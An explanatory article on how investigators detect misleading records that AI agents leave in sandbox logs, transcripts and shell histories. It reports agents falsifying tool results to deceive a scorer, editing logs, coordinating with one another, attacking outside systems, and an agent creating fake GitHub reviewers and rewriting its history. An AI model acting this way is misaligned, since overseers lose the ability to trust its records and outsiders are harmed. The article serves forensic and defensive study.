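# Detecting misleading records that AI agents leave in sandbox logs

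## What a sandbox records, and which records the agent can write to

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop through tools, such as a command line. The model requests an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. Developers usually confine the commands to a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, to limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. The sandbox, the software around it and the services the agent contacts all record this activity. These records include shell histories, process logs, network logs and a running transcript of the model's requests and their results.

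Investigators read sandbox records after something goes wrong, and evaluators read them to learn how an agent reached a result. Both need to recognise a *misleading artifact*, which is a record or leftover that would lead an investigator to a false conclusion, whether or not the agent intended it. The methods for finding such artifacts are partly drawn from digital forensics (the recovery and interpretation of data stored on computers), intrusion detection and secure logging. The new difficulty is largely that an agent with a command line often runs on the machine that stores the log of its actions, under the same user account that owns the log.

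### One harmless command

Suppose a user asks an agent to create an empty file on a Linux machine, and the agent runs `touch notes.txt`. This command can leave traces in half a dozen places.

The program that runs the agent's loop, which developers call a harness, scaffold or runtime, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and whatever memory it keeps. It then sends this prompt to the model, often over the internet to a company that hosts the model and may keep a copy of the prompt. The local record of the prompt can be incomplete. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the disk traces of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and finds that it does not permanently store the full context the model received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation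 of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so evaluators need to do some work to establish what the agent saw.

The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use a service. The harness writes the request into the transcript, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results. OpenClaw keeps its transcript as a file in JSON, a text format for structured data. The entry for a command holds the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. A separate runtime log records, under the same identifier, when the tool started and finished. OpenClaw deletes these logs after 24 hours.

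The reply may also contain reasoning, and the harness stores whatever the provider releases. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return their reasoning as full text, while the providers of current flagship models send a summary and an encrypted block. Even the full text often leaves out cues that shaped the model's answer.

Next, the executor (the part of the harness that runs tool calls and returns their output) passes the command to a shell. Shells such as Bash keep a history of commands entered at an interactive prompt. Many executors start a fresh shell for each command, without a prompt, and in that mode Bash saves no history by default. An empty shell history in an agent's sandbox is therefore normal. Other executors keep an interactive shell open, which records history much as it would for a person.

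The shell starts the `touch` program by making a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. `touch` then makes a system call to create the file, and the kernel adds the file's name to a directory and sets the file's timestamps. The kernel also emits records of these calls, but only if an administrator has set audit rules that cover them. The records give the program, the process and user numbers, the time and whether each call succeeded. A logging service then stores the records on the machine or forwards them elsewhere.

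A hypervisor is the host software that runs a virtual machine. It handles the write to the virtual disk as changed blocks of data, so someone must interpret the file system to recover the name `notes.txt`. A container has no kernel of its own, so the host's kernel does the recording.

`touch` sends nothing over the network. The only traffic comes from the harness reporting back to the model. A network monitor can record the addresses, times and volume of this traffic but usually cannot read its content. According to Gruber and Hilgert, network captures from an earlier study of AutoGen, a framework for building agents, showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but the messages were encrypted.

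`touch` also prints nothing when it succeeds, so its result in the transcript is an empty output with an error flag, a time and sometimes an exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The harness includes this result in its next request to the model, so the provider's copy gets it one step late. As Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hearsay*, the last result of a run is never sent to the model, so traffic with the model doesn't contain it.

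The same request may leave different traces each time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Configuration files and directory layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the model's reasoning and choice of tools varied. A missing trace is therefore weaker evidence that an action didn't happen than it would be for conventional software, because the agent may have done the same thing another way.

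### Who writes each record

The *trust boundary* separates the components an agent can alter from those it cannot. Its position depends on the deployment, so several answers in the last column below are conditional.

| Record | Writer | What it captures | What it omits | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell history | The shell, inside the sandbox | Commands entered at an interactive prompt | Most commands run without a prompt; all output | Yes; it is an ordinary file in the user's account |
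| Application logs | Each program, including the harness | Events the developer chose to log | Everything else; older entries, where the program deletes them | Usually, if the program runs under the agent's account |
| Kernel audit records | The kernel, through a logging service | System calls that match a rule, with program, user, time and success | Activity outside the rules; program output; purpose | Not as an ordinary user; possibly with administrator rights in a virtual machine |
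| Transcript | The harness | Messages, tool calls and results | Replies the harness discards; effects that never appear in a command's output | Yes, if the file lies within reach of the agent's tools |
| Reasoning trace | The model, with the provider deciding what to release | Stated reasons and rejected alternatives | Reasoning that the provider withholds or the model never puts into words | The model composes it; the stored copy is as exposed as the transcript |
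| Hypervisor telemetry | Host software beneath the virtual machine | Disk, memory and network activity of the whole machine | File names and commands, until someone interprets the data | No, unless the agent escapes the sandbox |
| Network telemetry | A firewall, proxy or gateway | Addresses, times and volumes; content where a proxy can decrypt it | Local actions; most encrypted content | Not if the device sits outside the sandbox |
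| Records of outside services | A model provider, mail gateway or authorization server | Requests that reached the service | Anything that never reached it | No, though the agent supplies the requests |

In the table, telemetry means records that a system produces automatically, and none of it is inherently complete. A kernel monitor that follows one process can miss other processes that the first one starts, as well as containers that a background service launches for it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) had to extend their monitor to cover both.

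*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a constructed case to show why it matters who writes a record. A firm's policy lets its agent email a document to an outsider only if a person has already approved that document and recipient. For one email, three separately written records agree. The agent cited an approval in its log, the firm's authorization server recorded that approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching fingerprint of the attachment. For another email, the agent's chat interface logged that a person had confirmed the message, but the authorization server held no approval. An investigator with only the agent's log would have found a confirmation in the second case and might well have looked no further.

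The agent influences the content of the records no matter where the sandbox boundary is drawn. It cannot rewrite the gateway's log, but it chose the recipient and the attachment recorded there. A transcript stored outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit it, still contains the agent's description of its own work, which may be inaccurate.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. It asks the organisations that deploy the agent to protect the logs. This division of responsibility could fail if the developer has already put the log where the agent's tools can reach it.

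### Agent logs beside operating-system logs

Operating systems have long had to protect logs from human users. The Linux kernel can stop ordinary users from tampering with a log through strict permissions on the log directory, a file attribute that allows additions but no rewriting, or mandatory access control, a system-wide policy that users cannot relax. Pirch and colleagues use these protections as a standard for agents. In their analogy, the model is the untrusted user, the harness is the kernel, and tools are the system calls through which the user acts. By that reasoning, only the harness should be able to write to the log.

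Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple JSON log file, which has less protection than an operating system gives its logs, and that malicious tools or skills can overwrite it. (A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes including programs, that extends what an agent can do.) They attribute this weakness to the agents' architecture. In many of these agents, the model's control loop, tools, memory and file access all share one level of trust, so no lower layer can block a write.

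They also tested four open-source assistants, restoring each to a clean snapshot before every trial. Tampering with the log file succeeded at least once in three tries on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw's developers built it with security as a main aim. Tampering failed on Nanobot. Nanobot's sandbox, which the testers had switched on, seems a better explanation than its logging, because Pirch and colleagues rate it as having no protected logging.

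That test covered only four assistants, which run in environments their users control, and the testers kept the recommended settings where they could. They excluded coding agents, which they describe as more tightly controlled. The attacker in the log test was a person who sent the agent messages, so the result shows what an agent's tools can reach, not how often agents would tamper unprompted.

Dai and colleagues found that none of sixteen agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep nothing comparable. A language model made these judgments from the source code, citing file and line, and a model from a second vendor also found no exception. Better file permissions would stop an agent from overwriting its log, but an outsider would still have to trust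 the harness. Removing that dependence calls for recorders outside the sandbox.

### Ways a record can mislead

Investigators use *anti-forensics* for actions that make digital evidence scarcer, less reliable or harder to interpret. Ryan Harris (2006) defined it as any attempt to compromise the "availability or usefulness of evidence" and sorted the techniques into four classes. *A Framework and Demo for Preventing Anti-Computer Forensics* (Simmons, Jones and Simmons, 2011) summarises these classes.

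*Destroying evidence* means making an existing record useless to the investigation. Records can also disappear through routine housekeeping, as OpenClaw's runtime logs do after a day. But when a user deletes an OpenClaw session, the program only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still find it on the disk.

*Hiding evidence* takes it out of plain sight, but a thorough search can recover it. *Eliminating the source* prevents the data from being stored at all, which Simmons and colleagues consider severely damaging to an investigation. This can also happen without anyone intending it. For example, AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging before the forensic study mentioned above, and the researchers recovered no structured record of tool calls.

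*Counterfeiting evidence* means forging it so that it differs from the truth. Researchers have studied this class the most. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on anti-forensics and counted 42 on falsifying or manipulating data, 29 on hiding it and 19 on wiping traces.

Agents require two more classes. The first is *flooding*, in which irrelevant activity buries the entries that matter. Every entry in a flooded log may be genuine, in which case a search for forgeries finds nothing. Producing that much activity by hand takes a person effort, but an agent can take thousands of steps on an ordinary task.

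The second is the *confusing by-product*, which an agent leaves without intending to confuse anyone, such as an abandoned script, a temporary file, or a summary written before the last test failed. Gruber and Hilgert describe a subtle example in OpenClaw, which can hand part of a task to a subagent, a temporary helper with its own transcript. That transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as messages from the user, so an investigator who opens it first may blame a person for the parent agent's request.

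Specialists disagree about whether unintended traces count as anti-forensics. Schneider and colleagues emphasize intentional use because they consider technologies neutral in themselves. *Anti-forensics* (Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger, 2016) uses a broader definition that includes tools not designed to obstruct an investigation, such as virtual private networks and built-in encryption. The broader definition is a better starting point for an agent's records, because a false lead wastes the same amount of the investigator's time whatever produced it, and the evidence of intent, mainly the reasoning trace, is partial at best. However, it could apply the term "anti-forensics", which sounds like an accusation, even to a stray temporary file. The neutral term *misleading artifact* avoids that problem.

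### Unaltered, complete and true

Readers of logs easily confuse three properties. A log is *unaltered* if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It is *complete* if it has an entry for every event of the kind it covers, and *true* if its entries match what happened. Zhao notes that financial auditors test completeness and truth separately, by checking that every event was recorded and that recorded events took place.

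Dai and colleagues showed that a record can be unaltered since it was written and still be incomplete or false. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later changes can be detected. They then made aider's harness write false records as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, correctly, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

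Zhao's constructed case contains a similar gap. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that its log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The signature is not enough to establish which of these happened, and Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender.

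Records can also have misleading gaps when no one has interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one of Dai and colleagues' experiments. Every entry in such a record can be true, and the file looks complete. Across 365 records that nobody had tampered with, they found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, so the overall share is a poor guide to other products.

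Missing entries can change the meaning of those that remain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that shows an agent sending an email after it queried customer data. The record omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked, the agent's rewording of the message, and a person's approval of the second version. From the remaining entries alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or a retry designed to get around the policy.

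A log can also be altered without anything in it becoming false, as when an operator blacks out a password before sharing the log.

Truth is the hardest of the three to check from a log, because information can already be false when it is first recorded. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues placed a small program between the test software and the harness. It changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the transcript. The transcript and a separate log of the traffic with the model both accurately recorded what the harness had received, so both were wrong about the test. In all 11 runs that had a failure to disguise, the discrepancy showed up in the process records, where the test program's exit code still marked a failure.

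## What AI agents have been found doing to their records

Dai and colleagues falsified a coding agent's records to test which checks would detect it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, some agents at OpenAI falsified what their transcripts showed about the commands they ran, though nobody had asked them to. Later that month, an agent that a British government institute was testing edited its public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after someone accused it of submitting malware.

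The first case involves the agents' own transcripts, and the second involves other people's records. The OpenAI agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, while the agent on GitHub was trying to fool a person.

### The test at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in real software. Each agent receives a target program with a specified vulnerability and has to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. The instructions allow only the specified vulnerability, but many targets cannot be broken into that way, roughly 30 to 40 per cent by the ExploitGym developers' estimate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

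OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the others. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared repository of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI scored the benchmark.

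METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did to their records. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

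OpenAI could redact the report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

### False results in the transcripts

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check. They assumed that a language model would read each transcript, find where the flag first appeared, and disqualify any agent that had obtained it without breaking in.

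The agents worked on falsifying transcripts to get past this check, but according to METR, OpenAI had never switched it on. They could have passed by just submitting the flag.

METR used a language model to classify the transcripts under a narrow definition, and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Looser searches, which also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave figures of around 50 per cent. More than 15 per cent of the assignments that one coordinating agent handed out were about manipulating transcripts, a larger share than the subject had on the board as a whole.

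At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain clear evidence of a falsified tool call, where the command or result shown doesn't match what the machine did. At least a dozen agents helped to develop methods for falsifying calls, and nearly a hundred reproduced them. By the end of 9 July, a day after the board began, at least 30 transcripts held a false result. When one of the early methods appeared, another agent immediately asked whether it could fake the capture of a flag. The developer replied that it could, but advised more testing first.

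The falsifications METR found were all small trials and easy to spot. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found no agent that falsified many calls or used a false result to pass its task. A reader who took all 96 transcripts at face value would have been wrong about little more than a few test commands.

The count of 96 is a minimum. METR knows of cases that its classifier missed, including one by the agent that founded the board, and suspects that it missed others because much of the activity took place in background processes that are hard to follow. Careful falsifications would also be harder to find than crude ones. METR argues that hiding all trace of a falsification is a large step from leaving a test marker, so if agents had gone that far, some intermediate cases should have turned up. This argument seems reasonable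 because the agents announced their results to one another so freely. But METR did not search the board thoroughly for such announcements, and it delegated most of its reading to language models that it calls "often-unreliable".

An agent using this method had to prepare the falsification, and the preparations were visible in its transcript, which helped the investigators. A reader who finds these preparations knows roughly where the transcript stops being reliable, even if the false entries that follow are convincing.

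The experiments also seem to have cut some records short. METR reports that several agents appear to have crashed their own machines or lost the ability to run commands. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a result. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours, and another agent warned the board to abandon the experiment they had been running. METR did not confirm that the experiment caused the stoppages. If it did, a failed attempt to tamper with those transcripts cut them off, and an investigator could easily mistake that for an ordinary fault.

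### Logs inside the container

The agents also found log files in their own containers, and METR says they commonly edited them. The edits didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. Most of the agents seemed to understand this, and one wrote in its reasoning that the log it could edit was "Not source of truth," but some deleted entries anyway. An agent that had just exposed itself to a forbidden flag considered removing its recent message files and reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." Another wondered whether changing its transcript would be ethical, and added that somebody would probably notice.

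Agents that had already seen the flag needed to remove an old entry, because adding false ones was not enough. METR found many attempts to do this but no successes up to 13 July, the last day it had agreed to examine. It cannot rule out a success, particularly after that date, because agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July and METR had no transcripts from that period.

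The transcript storage therefore seems to have been secure. Agents could not reach the place where OpenAI kept the transcripts, so they could not change existing entries. However, some agents gained control of part of the executor, and the transcripts recorded the false results it returned. The trust boundary separated the agents from the stored file, but it also needed to separate them from the executor.

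METR noticed that the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the models may never have learned to expect a scorer to look at it. The agents' plans to falsify tool calls appear in plain words in the same files as the falsified calls. Without those plans, an investigator who found the word "SPOOFTEST" in an output would have had little evidence of what it was for.

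### Wrong names and harmless labels

The board was also an unreliable record of who had written each post, because agents signed posts by typing a name, and any agent could type any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to attach cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. METR counted at least 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages, out of roughly 63,000 non-file messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

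METR could usually identify who wrote a post by finding the matching action in a transcript. It also looked for agents that had edited or deleted posts, and found only failed attempts. However, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so METR does not rule out late changes.

Agents also left misleading records in systems belonging to outsiders. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face. It titled the proposal "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as a temporary network check. (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of code changes.) A second agent described a malicious configuration file as a metadata test. Neither agent altered a log entry. Hugging Face's systems accurately recorded the false descriptions that the agents had typed.

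Agents also placed their own content in OpenAI's package repository under the name of a trusted test image, in an attempt to make the test load it and give them an easier target. OpenAI found no evidence that any other process had used the substitute, but a person who checked only the image's name in the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

METR found little evidence that agents tried to mislead people, and it regards the labels at Hugging Face as some of the strongest. Agents reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step. They reasoned only rarely and weakly about avoiding human attention. METR says its searches could have missed a few stronger examples.

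An agent can also falsify a record because the task seems to require it. OpenAI describes an earlier training run in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site. The instructions required the post's update time to show a particular moment in April 2025, but the interface had no setting for the time. The agent gained administrator rights, changed the stored time and received a reward for completing the task. An investigator who relied on that timestamp would misdate the post, even though the agent showed no sign of trying to hide anything.

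### Where METR and OpenAI disagree

OpenAI's report agrees that the models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". On a plain reading, this conflicts with METR's statement that agents used their methods to "alter outputs in our actual transcripts".

The two organisations examined different material. METR read transcripts from about one week, nearly all from agents that had used the board. It could not query OpenAI's infrastructure directly, it did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report was outside its agreed scope. OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of training and evaluation runs. Its statement appears in a general discussion of how models cheat for reward, and OpenAI does not say there how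 many attempts it observed or which logs it means.

The graders and monitors may have read a different log from the one METR received. This would explain the conflict only if that log drew on a source other than the same executor, because the false results entered before anything was stored and would appear in every log the executor supplied. METR guesses that a scoring model would have used the same transcripts METR had received.

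OpenAI may instead mean that no agent changed an entry after the system recorded it. On that reading the two reports agree, because METR found the same. The transcripts were unaltered, though some of their entries were false, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI's sentence refers to attempts to manipulate "tool trajectories", and most readers would take that to include false tool results.

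A third possibility is that OpenAI means the outcome of the test. ExploitGym's scorer never read the transcripts, so no false entry could have changed a grade, which would explain the mention of graders. A test marker would also be unlikely to deceive a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning when the agent has just explained that it is testing a false output.

The second reading, perhaps combined with the third, looks the most likely. Even so, OpenAI's wording is too strong, because a general statement about millions of runs does not outweigh METR's specific transcripts with false outputs. For anyone using these transcripts as evidence, the safe assumption is that earlier entries were probably not rewritten and that some tool results are false.

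The two reports describe nearly the same motive. OpenAI also found that the models stated their deceptive plans very openly in their reasoning, and that they were trying to get past automated graders. It found little sign that they were trying to thwart human reviewers.

### The agent on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test that were directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted availability, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos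 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's count, in which the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

Most of the 19 actions belong to one long sequence by a single agent. It found a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It created several false identities to get the change accepted. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing how the agent used one of them. After a GitHub user warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then posted a supportive review from a second account. According to a summary of its reasoning, it delayed the review by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its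 independent verification.

AISI says that the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the editing as rewriting Git history, which programmers rely on to see who changed what in a project's files. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. The project's maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

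All of these records were on GitHub. AISI reconstructed the episode from its own transcripts of the runs, which it searched automatically and then had specialists read. On GitHub, one user proposed a change, a second objected, and a third reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, but according to the transcripts the first and third users were the same agent.

The agent also left a message for other AI agents in which it falsely claimed that the change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents on the same challenge could use them. AISI confirms that later agents found and used accounts left in this way. Both actions would complicate an investigation that had only the public record. In particular, one account's activity may come from several runs, so the account name is poor evidence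 of which agent acted.

AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. The removal protected other users, but it left outsiders with less of the original evidence to examine, so they must rely more on AISI's account.

The agent explicitly planned to make a review look independent, but whether it meant to deceive real people is harder to establish. According to iTnews, the agent considered in its reasoning whether its surroundings were real. It judged that GitHub probably was, but still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed. Anthropic examined the transcripts and published its assessment in October. Bot Mutiny quotes it as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that Anthropic considered the overreach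 and dishonesty severe.

In both incidents, the first useful warning came from security monitoring rather than from someone reading a transcript. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the July attack after a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving account permissions. Investigators then used the transcripts to work out what had happened.

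### How common this is, and what the agents intended

METR's figures of 7 per cent and 20 per cent describe agents that had joined a group already working on ways to cheat, because of how OpenAI selected the transcripts. It found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and most of the rest by searching for use of the message board. METR did not examine the tens of thousands of other agents that ran the same benchmark.

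Most of the agents in the 96 transcripts copied a tampering method that another agent had posted with instructions, so the transcripts don't represent 96 separate decisions to invent one. The number might have been far lower if the agents had been properly isolated, since METR found only a few that had falsified a tool call before the first widely shared method appeared. AISI likewise says that the 19 actions it reported were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort.

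The tests also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 22 per cent that no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. METR reported in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. But difficulty only partly explains the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

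Safeguards were also weaker than in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that its production software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but the measurement covers only break-ins, so it would not count an agent that stays inside its sandbox and edits a log there.

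Larger searches have the same limitation. After four incidents in which its model Claude reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automated filter had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the four known incidents but nothing else as severe. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts for behaviour similar to the July case. Both searches suggest that serious actions against outsiders are rare in tests, but neither measures how often agents tamper with records. Anthropic's filter would have missed an agent that falsified a local file without accessing the internet. Any search of transcripts also undercounts agents that hid their tampering well.

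Researchers disagree about how much intent to read into such behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on the AISI case: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, gives more weight to the fact that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen routes that nobody authorised.

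Mitchell's explanation fits the break-ins better than the false records. AISI's task called for hacking, but no one told the agent to invent a reviewer or disguise its earlier work, and AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive. The OpenAI agents' reasoning is also explicit about deceiving, and one agent proposed a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. These agents intended to create false records. Their stated reason was nearly always to complete the task or to help other agents complete theirs, and there is little evidence that they specifically wanted to hide from human overseers.

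The evidence of intent comes almost entirely from the agents' reasoning, which METR could read in full and AISI could read at least in part. Most investigators will see less of this reasoning, often only a provider's summary. From the tool calls alone, they could still show that a result was false, but they would often be unable to tell deliberate falsification from a failed test or a fault in the executor.

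## Finding false entries in shell histories, process records and timestamps

An investigator who cannot read the agent's reasoning can still examine the machine, or a copy of its disk and memory. One action usually leaves several traces there, written by different programs. A false entry therefore has to match the time, user and order of events in every other trace that the event would have left. If a shell history lists a compiler run, there should also be a process record for the compiler and an output file with a matching time.

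Removing an entry is itself an action on the machine, so it can leave evidence. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that tampering leaves. *First-order traces* are contradictions within the altered data, such as a browser history that disagrees with the browser's cache. *Second-order traces* come from the act of altering the data, such as a record that an editing tool ran. Removing a second-order trace can leave another.

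In the same study, ten master's students had two weeks to make two events on a running Windows machine appear in the reverse order. One student kept cleaning up after each change and described a "chain of issues" in which every fix produced new traces. Another decided not to start cleaning up because the work "would continue indefinitely". Ten students and one task are too few to show how often tampering succeeds. But the students had to work through the programs of a live machine, as an agent does, whereas most earlier experiments let the forger edit a copy of the disk at leisure.

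### Gaps and impossible orderings

A program normally adds new lines to the end of a text log, so the times should get later from top to bottom. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) point out in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* that someone who changes a time without moving the line leaves it out of order. Serial numbers, such as those in Linux audit records, allow a stricter check, because a missing number or a high number with an early time needs an explanation.

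Out-of-order times and missing entries often have innocent explanations. Programs that do several jobs at once may write their lines slightly out of order, and a clock correction can move the time backwards. Systems routinely replace a full log with a new one and eventually delete the old one. The kernel can also lose audit records when it produces them faster than the logging service accepts them. A check for these signs will miss a false entry with a plausible time in the right place, and will miss a deletion from an unnumbered log unless a remaining entry depends on the deleted one.

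*CAT detect (computer activity timeline detection)* (Marrington, Baggili and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that automatically searches a computer's timeline for events that are missing or out of sequence. The tool builds the timeline from *recorded events*, which come from log files, and *inferred events*, which come from file timestamps. For instance, a user must log in before doing anything else. If the timeline includes a file belonging to a user but no earlier login by that user, either the login record is missing or the file names the wrong user. One of the timelines in Marrington's *Test Queries* contains this contradiction, with activity by a user called "Baddie" who has not logged in. Another shows a consistent session by the same user.

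This approach finds only contradictions that someone has written a rule for. The login rule would also raise false alarms in most agent sandboxes, where the harness starts commands directly and nobody logs in. Sandbox examiners need other rules, for example that every process must have a parent that was already running, or that a downloaded file must follow a network connection.

*Indicator Removal* (2017, last revised in May 2026), part of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that attackers may delete only the log entries likely to draw attention and leave normal activity in place. An examiner who looks only for empty logs would miss these deletions. *Indicator Removal* adds that deeper forensic analysis may still recover the deleted entries.

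MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection of Indicator Removal Across Platforms* (2025) bases detection on sequences of events. On Linux, it recommends looking for shell histories, system logs and audit logs that are deleted or overwritten after a user gains higher privileges or a suspicious process starts. For containers, it recommends monitoring the places where logs are stored or exported, especially for storage that is unexpectedly disconnected while files disappear. Investigators choose which paths, users and containers to cover.

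Those choices depend on the investigator knowing what normal activity looks like, which is harder to establish for an agent. Many agents have administrator rights from the start and routinely delete temporary files. MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection of Command History Clearing* suggests flagging users who don't normally use a terminal, but an agent may do all its work in one. MITRE gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its rules, so they are more useful as a list of places to look than as a test for tampering.

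### Commands without processes, and processes without commands

If the kernel's audit rules cover every program start, an examiner can compare the shell history with the process records. A history line with no matching process may be false, and a process with no matching history line may mean that someone removed the line.

Both mismatches have common innocent causes. The shell runs some commands, such as `cd`, without starting a program, and a mistyped command leaves a line in the history but starts nothing. Conversely, one line that runs a build tool can start hundreds of processes that have no history lines of their own. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal: Clear Command History* (2020) recommends focusing on sessions with missing or wiped history, but every session would be missing its history in a sandbox whose executor runs commands without an interactive shell prompt.

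An examiner can settle many of these cases by checking the parent process. Audit records identify the process that started each program, so the examiner can follow the chain back to an interactive shell, a build tool or the executor. Only commands typed at a prompt should appear in the shell history.

Besides its record, a command should usually leave a product, such as a compiled program or a downloaded package. If the product is missing, the command may have failed or written it somewhere else, or a later step may have deleted it. Finding the product doesn't prove that the command ran, because another program could have created the same file.

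Matching commands to processes also misses what happens inside a program that is already running. A single Python process can read, change and delete thousands of files, but a log of program starts will contain only one entry. Many harnesses also have a separate tool for editing files that runs no shell command and starts no new process. The administrator needs audit rules for file access to see these changes, and those rules produce far more data.

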